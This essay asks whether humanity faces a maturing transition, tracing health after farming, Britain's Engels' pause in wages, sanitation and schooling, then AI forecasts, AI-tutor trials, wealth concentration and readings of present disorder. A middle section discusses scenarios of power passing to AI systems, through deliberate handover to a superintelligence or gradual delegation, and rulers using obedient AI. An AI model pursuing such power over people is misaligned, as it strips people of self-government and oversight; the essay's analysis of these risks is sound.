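Bones take time to react to illness, so a mark on a skeleton shows that the person survived for a while. Suppose a famine strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the first, 80 die before their bones can change and 20 survive with marks. In the second, where the children are stronger, 20 die before their bones can change and 80 survive with marks. An archaeologist who later digs up all 200 will find marks on 20% of the skeletons from the first village and 80% from the second, and may wrongly conclude that the second village was less healthy.

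The skeletons in a cemetery also don't represent everyone who was alive at the time. Children who died at ten were probably sicker than those who survived. And a growing population has more children in it, so it buries more of them even if each child's risk of dying stays the same.

Researchers can get around part of the problem by separating healed bone damage from active damage. Skeletons from medieval London show that people with active damage tended to die younger than their peers, while those with healed damage tended to live longer. Counting all damage as a sign of bad health is therefore a mistake.

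The objection also applies to height and teeth. If farming kept more sickly children alive, they would have grown into short adults and lowered the average height. Nicklisch and colleagues found that tooth decay increased with age, so farmers who lived longer would also have had worse teeth. The skeletons are therefore weaker evidence of a decline in health than the count of 19 out of 21 suggests. Although the objection makes the evidence ambiguous, it gives no reason to think that farming made people healthier.

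Farming is also a poor precedent for an abrupt change, because nobody would have noticed the transition within a lifetime. Stock and colleagues describe people in the eastern Mediterranean gathering and grinding wild grain thousands of years before they farmed, and still hunting long after farming was well under way there, about 9,000 years ago.

### Sixty years of growth and flat wages

The Industrial Revolution was much faster, and it left written records of pay and prices. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker in Britain with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

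The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of English workers in a book published in 1845, at about the time wages began to rise. It had lasted some sixty years, most of a worker's adult life.

Allen's annual growth rates show when wages fell behind.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
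| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

At these rates, output would have risen by about 42% and wages by 18% from 1780 to 1840. The gap is smaller than in the headline figures but still large. In the headline figures, output per worker in 1900 was 2.8 times its 1780 level and the real wage was 2.5 times its 1780 level, so wages had mostly caught up with output by then.

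Part of the delay came from slow growth. Even if wages had kept pace with output, they would have risen by only about 0.6% a year during the pause, which few people would notice from one year to the next.

The rest came from who received the gains. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%. Allen argues that the new technology made machines and factories more valuable, so their owners earned more. The owners saved and invested much of this income, which eventually raised capital per worker enough to push up wages, and labour's share recovered by about 1900. If he is right, the delay was a normal part of how the new technology spread.

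Other historians blame bad luck and bad policy. The wars with France and a run of poor harvests made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. From the 1870s, cheap American wheat increased what wages could buy. Allen replies that his model reproduces both the pause and the recovery without any of these events, so they may have been incidental. This is limited evidence, because a model built to fit one country's history can match it and still leave out a real cause.

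Economic historians also disagree about whether the pause happened. Gregory Clark estimates that wages rose faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, which would make workers the main winners. Allen finds neither estimate convincing. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded that manual workers' real wages had nearly doubled between the 1780s and 1850, with almost all the gain coming after about 1820. Their figures imply a delay of about forty years instead of sixty.

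Averages also hide the losses of people whose work the machines replaced. Hand-loom weavers were well off around 1800, but their pay fell by more than half over the next thirty years. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) still finds that the average real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840, and that the gap between high and low wages grew.

### Shorter lives in the towns

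Wages don't measure living conditions, which were deadly in the growing towns. In the early 1840s the statistician William Farr calculated that life expectancy at birth was 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney later estimated that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, though records from the 1820s are thin. Many deaths in infancy lowered these averages, so someone in Liverpool who reached twenty could expect to live well past 26.

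Life expectancy in England as a whole rose from about 35 in the 1780s to about 40 by the 1820s, then hardly changed until the 1870s. The average can stall even while villages and towns both slowly improve, if people keep moving from villages where they would live to 45 to towns where they would live to 30.

Records of army recruits show a similar pattern in height, with men born between the 1820s and the 1850s shorter than men born a little earlier. This sample may also be biased, because the army took volunteers. When civilian jobs paid well, fewer tall and healthy men enlisted, so recruits could have got shorter while the country got healthier.

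Babies were the last to benefit from industrialisation. Throughout the second half of the nineteenth century, about 150 of every 1,000 babies in England and Wales died before their first birthday. The rate began a lasting fall only after 1900, more than a century after the first cotton mills opened.

### Sewers, vaccines, schools and votes

The best early evidence that clean water saves lives comes from London's cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets in the south of the city. One drew its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, while the other had recently moved its intake upstream. The doctor John Snow counted deaths by supplier in the first seven weeks of the epidemic and found 315 per 10,000 houses for the first company and 37 for the second. Neighbours lived in similar houses and breathed the same air, so the water was the obvious difference.

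Cleaning up the towns took money and legal powers as well as pipes. Parliament passed a Public Health Act in 1848, but it left most towns free to do little. Many local voters were small property owners, whose local taxes would have risen to pay for sewers. Szreter argues that towns began to borrow and build on a large scale only after Parliament gave many working men the vote in 1867. An Act of 1875 then required local authorities to provide drainage.

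Vaccination owed very little to industry. Edward Jenner tested it in 1796 with material from a milkmaid's cowpox sore. Britain's Parliament made vaccination free in 1840 and compulsory for infants in 1853, but smallpox kept killing people elsewhere until the World Health Organization ran a global campaign that the United States and the Soviet Union both supported. The last natural case was in 1977, 181 years after Jenner's test.

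Schooling also arrived late. In 1840 about a third of English bridegrooms and half of brides signed the marriage register with a mark because they couldn't write their names. Parliament provided for schools everywhere in England and Wales in 1870, made attendance compulsory in 1880 and made most elementary schooling free in 1891. By 1900 only about 3% signed with a mark. Schooling improves health as well as pay, since the children of educated mothers are more likely to survive in nearly every country with good data.

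Workers had little bargaining power for most of the pause. Trade unions were illegal from 1799 to 1824, and Parliament gave them secure legal status only in 1871. Until 1875, courts could imprison a worker for breaking a contract. After the reform of 1832, about one man in five could vote. The reforms of 1867 and 1884 raised this to about three in five. Women gained the vote in two stages, in 1918 and 1928.

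### How much was technology and how much was politics?

The timing of British wage growth suggests that technology and investment started it. Real wages began to grow around 1840, more than twenty-five years before many working men could vote and thirty before unions were secure. Votes and unions therefore can't have started the rise, though they may have helped workers keep their share later. A parliament of the rich also made a political decision that probably helped, the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846.

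The timing seems to fit a political explanation better for health, because the large cities improved most after 1870. But incomes were rising by then too, and doctors were learning that germs cause disease. In the 1960s and 1970s the physician Thomas McKeown argued that better food had done more to improve health than medicine or sanitation. He pointed out that deaths from tuberculosis fell for about a century before doctors had a drug that cured it. Szreter replied that McKeown had credited food with whatever he couldn't attribute to medicine, without direct evidence that people were eating better.

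Later studies disagree about how much clean water reduced deaths. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller credited filtered and chlorinated water with nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees re-examined this with more cities and corrected data, and found that clean water had contributed little to the fall in total deaths. Snow's result still stands, but cholera was only one of many causes of death.

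The demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes and life expectancies in the 1930s and the 1960s, and found that life expectancy at any given income was higher in the 1960s. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy, and that most of the rest came from measures such as vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides and public health programmes. This is good evidence that countries don't have to become rich before they become healthy. It doesn't separate the effects of technology from those of politics, though, because vaccination depends on both inventing a vaccine and organising its delivery.

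China shows how much a government can help or harm its people. Life expectancy rose from around 40 in 1950 to the mid-60s by 1980, while the country was still very poor, helped by vaccination, basic schooling and village health workers. The same government's farm policies caused a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed tens of millions of people. China became much richer after 1978, when its leaders allowed markets and foreign trade. Much of the technology it adopted had existed for decades.

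Technology was necessary for most of the gains, since no government in 1750 could have provided antibiotics or chlorinated water. But politics strongly affected how long people waited for these gains, probably more for health than for wages. Better decisions could have shortened the wait after the Industrial Revolution, so it was unlike a child's adolescence, which is a fixed biological stage.

### A very large gain, with a recent slowdown

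Life eventually improved a great deal. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children worldwide died before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five now. At the old rate, more than 50 million of the children born each year would die that young. In 2024, 4.9 million children under five died, according to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). Global life expectancy has risen from a little over 30 in 1900 to about 73.

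Much of this happened recently. The under-five death rate has fallen by 60% since 1990, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026). But the annual rate of decline slowed from 3.9% between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5% since then. The death rate would halve in about 18 years at the faster pace and 46 at the slower one. Cheap, proven treatments could prevent most of the remaining deaths, so a lack of technology isn't the main obstacle.

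Extreme poverty followed a similar course. The World Bank's *Extreme poverty* estimates that around 60% of people lived in it in 1950 and attributes much of the later decline to economic growth, particularly in East and South Asia. The share fell for several decades before the number of people did. Sixty per cent of the 1950 population was about 1.5 billion people, and the World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number at around 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. The fastest progress therefore came about two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began.

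Progress against extreme poverty has stalled. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that one person in ten lives on less than $3.00 a day, the same share as in 2019. If poverty had kept falling at its 2000–2013 pace, 243 million fewer people would be below that line. Another 2.9 billion people live on between $3.00 and $8.30 a day, and many of them could fall back below $3.00 after an illness or a bad harvest. The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports that a broader UN measure of poverty, which covers things such as schooling, clean water and electricity, rose to 1.2 billion people in 2026. Population growth explains much of that increase, and only 13 of the 108 countries had new data, so the evidence that poverty is rising is weaker than the evidence that progress has stalled.

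More than half of the people in extreme poverty live in nine countries. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict, weak government, or both. Many of these people still use technologies that rich countries replaced a century ago, although the replacements have been on sale for their whole lives.

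## Would life improve after a transition driven by AI?

AI might improve lives sooner than farming and industry did, because it could speed up medical research directly, without waiting for economic growth to pay for it. The most detailed optimistic case is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei expects powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from when AI surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can plan experiments for people or laboratory robots to carry out.

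### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei rejects the idea that such AI would solve every problem within days, because most problems take more than intelligence to solve. Being cleverer would do little for biologists who are waiting for mice to age, just as hiring more pilots would do little for an air force that has run out of planes.

He lists other limits besides the speed of experiments. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable even with vastly more computing power. The laws of physics limit how many transistors fit on a chip. Regulations and public fears have also held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power. He expects AI to get around many of these obstacles eventually, for instance by using cells in a dish to learn what researchers now learn from live animals.

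He bases his case for a tenfold speed-up on how biology has advanced. He estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

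Amodei also argues that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Some of that delay came from missing data, which weakens the example, since Amodei himself lists lack of data as a limit. Researchers worked out what CRISPR was for in 2005 by matching its sequences to those of viruses, using databases that barely existed in the 1980s.

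He has a good answer to the objection that clinical trials take years. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and small effects are hard to detect. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months. But a trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease must still wait to see who develops it, unless researchers find an early sign they can trust.

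Amodei's list of likely results includes treatments for nearly all infectious diseases and most mental illnesses, a 95% fall in cancer, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He supports the cancer forecast by noting that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years, 87% in 100 and 95% in 148. The lifespan forecast is much shakier. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century largely because fewer children died, which can't happen again on that scale, and nobody has yet lived past 122. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is a different problem but still relies on the twentieth-century trend.

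Even the 64% fall in cancer deaths, if it came within a decade, would be a faster improvement than any in the first century of industrialisation. But he is less confident that the benefits would spread, and guesses that about half of the health gains might reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year. Income per head in sub-Saharan Africa, now about $2,000, would then reach at most $12,400 after ten years, roughly a sixth of today's American level. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI will make peace or democracy more likely, so he is optimistic about only some of the improvements in the transition claim.

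### Institutions at the old speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the forecast to technology as a whole and expect a century of progress in less than a decade. They reason that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by people. Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has. They expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up most and, unlike Amodei, put drug development among the slower fields.

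"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the speed of such a transition by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

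If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trouble because people can't think ten times as fast. They compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. Official timetables don't speed up automatically either. In 2020 the American drug regulator didn't hold a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give 15 days' public notice.

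Delays in legislation could matter more if technology advanced faster. Britain's Parliament did not require towns to provide drainage until 21 years after Snow's study of cholera. If technology advanced ten times as fast and Parliament still took 21 years to act, about two centuries' worth of new technology, at the old pace, would arrive in that time.

Governments can sometimes act much faster. In spring 2020 Britain announced a scheme to pay the wages of workers whose jobs had stopped, and it was paying millions of them about a month later, though with a good deal of fraud and error. AI advisers could help too, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept. But a government that handles one emergency well may not be able to handle a new one every month, and it would have little time to learn from its mistakes.

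### What happened when students got AI tutors

Schools offer an early test of whether access to capable AI improves people's lives. Three randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 all found gains, but of very different sizes. The last column of the table shows where a student who would otherwise have been in the middle of the group would end up, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Trial | Effect of the tutor, in standard deviations | Middle student's new percentile |
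|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, junior secondary schools | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee, middle schools | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | 52nd to 53rd |
| University students preparing for an exam | +0.23 | 59th |

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial, which covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used Google's AI tutor in about half of their lessons. They planned the lessons, put students in pairs to work with the tutor, and then led a class discussion. The gain equals more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, partly because typical progress there is slow. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company set the tests and scaled the scores without knowing which students had used the tutor. The estimate of the gain is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval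 from 0.03 to 0.49.

Stronger students gained more. The trial's estimates put the gain at about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 for one the same distance below. So a tool that helps people on average can also widen the gap between them.

In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low spent two years following students at 18 Tennessee schools who were behind in mathematics. The students used the practice website Khan Academy with an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers, and gained about as much as earlier research would predict from the website alone. Almost all of them tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student,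 but most students don't use it that way. The programme cost about $15 per student a year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs thousands.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that AI tutoring improved learning by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students, and that those with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. But Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems and then did worse in exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance did not have this effect on exam results.

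None of these trials compared a better AI system with a worse one, so they can't show how much it would help to improve AI further. They do show that access to a capable system isn't enough. Learning depends on the student's effort, which a better tutor can encourage but not replace. Medicine may depend less on the effort of the people it helps, since a vaccine protects even those who take no interest in how it works.

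### Who would own the wealth?

A rich society could still leave most people poor if a few people owned nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if machines replaced most workers, income would go mainly to the owners of capital and land, and ownership is already much more unequal than income. People without property could no longer catch up by working hard.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then makes output ten times as large, but the workers' share falls to 5%. They now receive 50 units, a sixth less than before. The workers' share fell far less than this during Engels' pause in Britain.

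By the same arithmetic, a tax of 10% of output would raise 100 units, enough to give workers two and a half times their original income while leaving the owners far richer than before. Amodei thinks that democracies would probably make the most valuable treatments available to everyone, and that competition would bring prices down, as it did for mobile phones. He finds inequality of wealth harder to solve and suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

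Amodei also expects people to keep their jobs for a while. If AI does 90% of a job, the person who does the other 10% becomes more productive and may earn more. Even if AI were better at everything, people could specialise in the work where its lead was smallest. Economists call this comparative advantage. People could then still do something useful, but the work might not pay enough to live on. Amodei thinks AI will eventually become so cheap that today's economic system no longer makes sense.

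Gaps between countries could widen too. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. If they follow the same super-exponential path, with one a fixed number of years ahead, the ratio increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of output that follows e^(t²), where t is time. An economy one unit of time ahead is e^(2t+1) times as large as the other, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. The example assumes the follower has to repeat every step. In practice, poorer countries have often grown quickly by copying what others invented, though the leader might try to prevent such copying.

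### Rulers who need nobody

Somebody must have the power to impose the tax in the example above. Ordinary people have had some of that power because the rich and powerful needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Even a dictator relies on officials and soldiers, who can change sides. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that robot soldiers and AI officials would follow orders, so a ruler who controlled them could ignore everyone else.

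Such a regime might also last much longer than earlier ones. Human supporters waver, age and die, but a government could keep a copy of an AI system it trusted and restore that copy if the system's behaviour changed.

Oil gives some idea of what happens when a government's income doesn't depend on most people's work. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. Equatorial Guinea found its large offshore fields in the 1990s under a dictator who had ruled since 1979, and most of its people stayed poor while average income soared. Two countries can't prove much, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on who holds power before the wealth arrives.

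MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to act before AI can replace workers and soldiers, for example by spreading data centres and chip factories across several democracies. Amodei hopes that AI could help citizens by guiding dissidents or making courts fairer. But he admits that better surveillance and propaganda would help dictators, and he expects freedom to survive only if people fight for it.

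### Handing over control

People could also lose power to the AI systems themselves. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that after moving to San Francisco she often heard the view that the best realistic outcome is for people to entrust the future to a benevolent superintelligence. A man who builds AI at a large company told her he didn't prefer this outcome, but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists and thought it much better than everyone dying. The writer Scott Alexander goes further, saying he would rather let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were satisfied that it shared their values.

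Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have agreed to be governed by it. It is hard to see what democracy would mean if voters could no longer change direction. Her evidence about opinion in San Francisco comes from conversations over a few weeks, so it can't show how common the view is. She also notes that people who build a technology aren't especially good at predicting its effects on society.

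A successful handover of power to AI might be the best thing that ever happened for someone who cares only about health, comfort and happiness, but it would be a serious loss to someone who thinks people should govern themselves, even if the AI governed well. Kant used "immaturity" to mean dependence on another's direction. In that sense, a handover would make humanity a permanent child, however rich and healthy everyone became.

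Teslo and Amodei also disagree about what people would do all day. Amodei thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people can enjoy a difficult pursuit even if a machine does it better, just as most people already enjoy things they are far from the best at. Teslo doubts that anyone has explained how people would remain useful to one another. Amodei's examples are mostly hobbies, which nobody else relies on, so they don't fully answer her.

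Control could pass to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe companies and governments delegating one task after another to AI because it does each one better. An organisation that insisted on human judgement would be slower and lose to rivals that didn't. Each step might be sensible and voluntary, yet together the steps could leave people with no influence over their economy or government.

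### A brief age of plenty

In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson argues, contrary to the comparison with childhood, that the present is an exceptional age of plenty. He expects most of our descendants to live near subsistence again, as our distant ancestors did.

Hanson argues that growth in income must eventually stop. If income doubled only once a century, after a million years it would have multiplied by 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010, but our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Population could keep rising until it had used up the surplus. Most people in rich countries have small families, but some groups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have large ones. A group of 50,000 that doubled every 20 years would outnumber today's world population in about 350 years. Hanson concludes that, unless some authority limited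 births, such groups would grow faster than the economy and bring income per head back down.

Hanson calls our age a dream because wealth protects us from our mistakes. A poor farmer who believes something false about crops may starve, while a rich society can spend vast sums on medicine that does no good and still prosper. He counts small families among these failures to adapt, but he is judging them by reproduction rather than welfare, and people who choose to have two children may be living as they wish.

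The argument's weakest step is the assumption that high birth rates will persist. Hutterite families are much smaller than they were in the mid-twentieth century, and children don't always keep their parents' customs. A commenter on Hanson's post also objected that whoever is in charge will probably restrict reproduction once it threatens their position. Even if the argument is right, plenty need not end soon. Growing at 2% a year, output would take about 8,100 years to multiply by 10^70.

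AI could shorten that period. At 30% growth a year, the same multiplication would take about 610 years. If digital minds could do every job, their owners could copy them as fast as they could build computers, which would push wages down towards the cost of running one more copy. So the explosive growth that optimists hope for might bring the return to subsistence closer. Hanson expects the people of that age to be "basically happy", but he gives no argument for this in the post.

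### Could humanity choose its future instead?

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats Hanson's scenario as one example of an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main precedent is farming, which could spread without anyone preferring the result. Early farmers were probably less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights with them. He argues that humanity can avoid this kind of future only if at least one of three conditions holds.

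A world government could ban practices that people don't want but that give their users an advantage. Groups could also cooperate without a common ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving one spot along each day. Countries later agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't reach them by sea.

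Technology could make cooperation easier. Rival countries might jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, if each could trust the other's work. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it is to establish that trust. Entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate but helped one side cheat. The winning program altered how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

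If an unchosen future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability has a lower limit:

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi doesn't assign probabilities to these conditions. Someone who thinks each has a 30% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of an unchosen future at 34% or more (0.7 cubed), leaving aside the possibility of extinction. To lower that minimum to 5%, each condition would need about a 63% chance. Even meeting a condition wouldn't guarantee a choice, because a world government might exist but fail to control competition, or might collapse after a million years.

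The remedy for competition could also worsen the danger of concentrated power. A government strong enough to stop every rival on Earth would be very hard to remove if it became cruel. Assadi warns that attempts to prevent an unchosen future may increase other risks. He also defines choice loosely. He would say humanity had chosen its future if some group of people had once decided what goals to give the AI systems that run the world, so a small ruling clique could meet that condition without asking anyone else.

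## Is present disorder a sign that a transition is near?

Rivalry between groups already causes war and bad government, and some people take the troubles of the 2020s as a sign that the transition is close. Disorder could be a symptom of immaturity, which the transition will cure. It could also be an effect of a transition that has already begun, as falling pay was for Britain's hand-loom weavers, or a warning that society is about to tip into a different state, which might be better or worse. Only the first of these explanations implies that the disorder will end.

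In his short 2005 essay *Humanity Grows Up*, Charles Eisenstein argues that humanity is in its adolescence and that its converging crises are its coming-of-age ceremony. He blames the crises on the urge to control nature and people, because each attempt at control creates new problems that people try to solve with more control. Schools, for example, respond to an incident with more cameras, locker searches and metal detectors. He expects this cycle to stop when people no longer see themselves as separate from one another and from nature.

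Eisenstein names a cause of disorder and a way to remove it, as the comparison with growing pains requires. But his explanation contradicts another part of the transition claim. He thinks using new technology to repair the damage from old technology is part of the problem, like an addict's next fix. On his account, an AI that helped people control the world more tightly would make the disorder worse.

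Great Transition Stories' *Growing Up* compares revolutions to teenage rebellion and settled institutions to adulthood. Both have existed for thousands of years, so the comparison can't show which stage humanity is in.

### How much could disorder raise the odds?

Disorder is evidence of a coming transition only if it is more common before transitions than at other times. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at the state of the world, that a transition has a 10% chance of starting in the next twenty years. Out of 1,000 such periods, 100 would come just before a transition. Suppose also that disorder is twice as common before a transition, occurring in 60 of those 100 periods (60%) and 270 of the other 900 (30%). Of the 330 disordered periods, 60 come before a transition, so seeing disorder should raise the estimate from 10% to about 18%.

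If disorder instead occurs in 30% of periods whether or not a transition follows, 30 of the 300 disordered periods come before a transition, and the estimate stays at 10%.

Disorder can't be strong evidence that a transition is near if it is also common in ordinary times. If half of ordinary periods are disordered, disorder can be at most twice as common before a transition, even if it comes before every one. The table shows how far someone who starts with a 10% estimate of a transition could raise it if disorder did come before every transition.

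| Share of ordinary periods with disorder | Highest possible estimate after seeing disorder |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 69% |

Signs of disorder overlap a lot, since wars help dictators and dictators start wars, so counting each sign separately would overstate the evidence. For example, if war, democratic decline and failing technology each doubled the odds independently, together they would raise the estimate from 10% to 47%.

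We have too few earlier transitions to measure how often disorder came first, and the Industrial Revolution gives little support to the idea that disorder means a transition is near. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed about 150 of every 100,000 people, according to Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked*. Most of the fighting took place in the German lands, which didn't industrialise for another two centuries. England's civil wars ended about ninety years before its first cotton mills opened.

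### Is the present unusually disordered?

By some counts it is. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) lists 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people. Rustad (2026) adds in *Conflict Trends* that more people died in battle in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

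The number of conflicts partly reflects how researchers count them. The 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, and Myanmar alone had five. Deaths are a better guide to how violent the world is, and by that measure the present is less unusual. Battle deaths peaked at 23 per 100,000 people in 1953 and were about 10 per 100,000 in the late 1960s, according to the website HumanProgress. Rustad's figure of roughly 153,000 battle deaths in 2025 works out at 1.9 per 100,000.

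The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, rightly warns that dividing by world population nearly always makes violence appear to fall, because population has grown so much. But population growth alone cannot explain the fall since 1953, because the number of deaths has fallen too. The 1953 rate of 23 per 100,000 meant about 620,000 deaths, four times the total for 2025.

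Clauset also tested whether a process with fixed rules could have produced the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In his model, a new war starts every 1.91 years on average, and its size is drawn at random from the sizes of past wars. Of the simulated histories, 62% contained a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, and 11% contained one at least as violent as 1914 to 1939. Long periods of relative peace or severe violence can therefore occur without any change in the underlying causes of war. The test would miss a modest change, and it leaves out civil wars, which make up most of today's conflicts.

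In *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), Our World in Data cautions that its catalogue of wars since 1400 is incomplete, particularly for the distant past and outside Europe. Missing wars make the past look more peaceful than it was, so better records would probably make the present look less exceptional.

Democracy has declined more clearly. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) scores each country from 0 to 1 using experts' judgements. Weighted by population, the average score has fallen by 30% since 2003, to its 1978 level. If every country counts equally, the average has fallen by only 10% since 2012, to its 1995 level. The two measures differ because several very populous countries, such as India, have become less democratic. The number of countries becoming less democratic rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025, while the number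 becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18.

This is a serious reversal, but only by the standards of the past fifty years. For most of history nobody lived in a country where every adult could vote.

The democratic decline also counts against two of the proposed links with a transition. Nord and colleagues find that democracy in the United States, whose companies lead the world in AI, has fallen back to its 1965 level, which would be surprising if advanced technology cured misrule. The decline also seems to have started too early to be an effect of an AI transition, because the average person's democracy score peaked almost two decades before the release of ChatGPT. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media may have contributed since then.

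*Political violence in democracies* (2025) concludes that researchers know surprisingly little about why riots, assassinations and other violence are more common in some democracies than in others.

If war deaths make the present disordered, then most of the twentieth century was disordered too. At least half of ordinary periods would then count as disordered, so present disorder could raise the estimated chance that a transition is near from 10% to at most 18%.

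### A golden age that keeps being late

The economist Carlota Perez has the most hopeful theory connecting disorder with technology. She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each of which upset the whole economy and began a long upsurge of development. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, each revolution has two periods, each lasting 20 to 30 years. In the installation period, investors pour money into the new technology until a bubble forms and bursts. Then, in the deployment period, institutions adapt, businesses expand steadily and many more people benefit.

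Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, writes that installation periods widen the gaps between rich and poor, and between companies, regions and countries. Some industries rise while others die, which Perez (2024) says creates conditions in which populism can grow. So if the world is late in an installation period, the theory predicts disorder, and better times could follow.

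It is hard to tell where the world is in the cycle. Perez dates the computing revolution from the early 1970s, so installation should have ended by about 2001, and the dot-com crash of 2000 fits that date. The golden age should then have filled the next 20 to 30 years. But in 2012 Perez wrote that the world was at a crucial turning point. In 2019, in a message that the newsletter Stratechery reproduces, she compared the present to the 1930s and said there had been two frenzies but no golden age. In 2022 she blamed the delay mainly on China's rise and the freedom of global finance. She now treats AI as part of the same revolution, which is about 55 years old.

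Others who use her theory think deployment began long ago. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) sets out their argument that Apple, Microsoft and Google have grown by reinvesting their own profits, as established companies do in a deployment period. Nobody can use the theory to tell that a golden age is about to start if the people who accept it can't agree on whether it already has.

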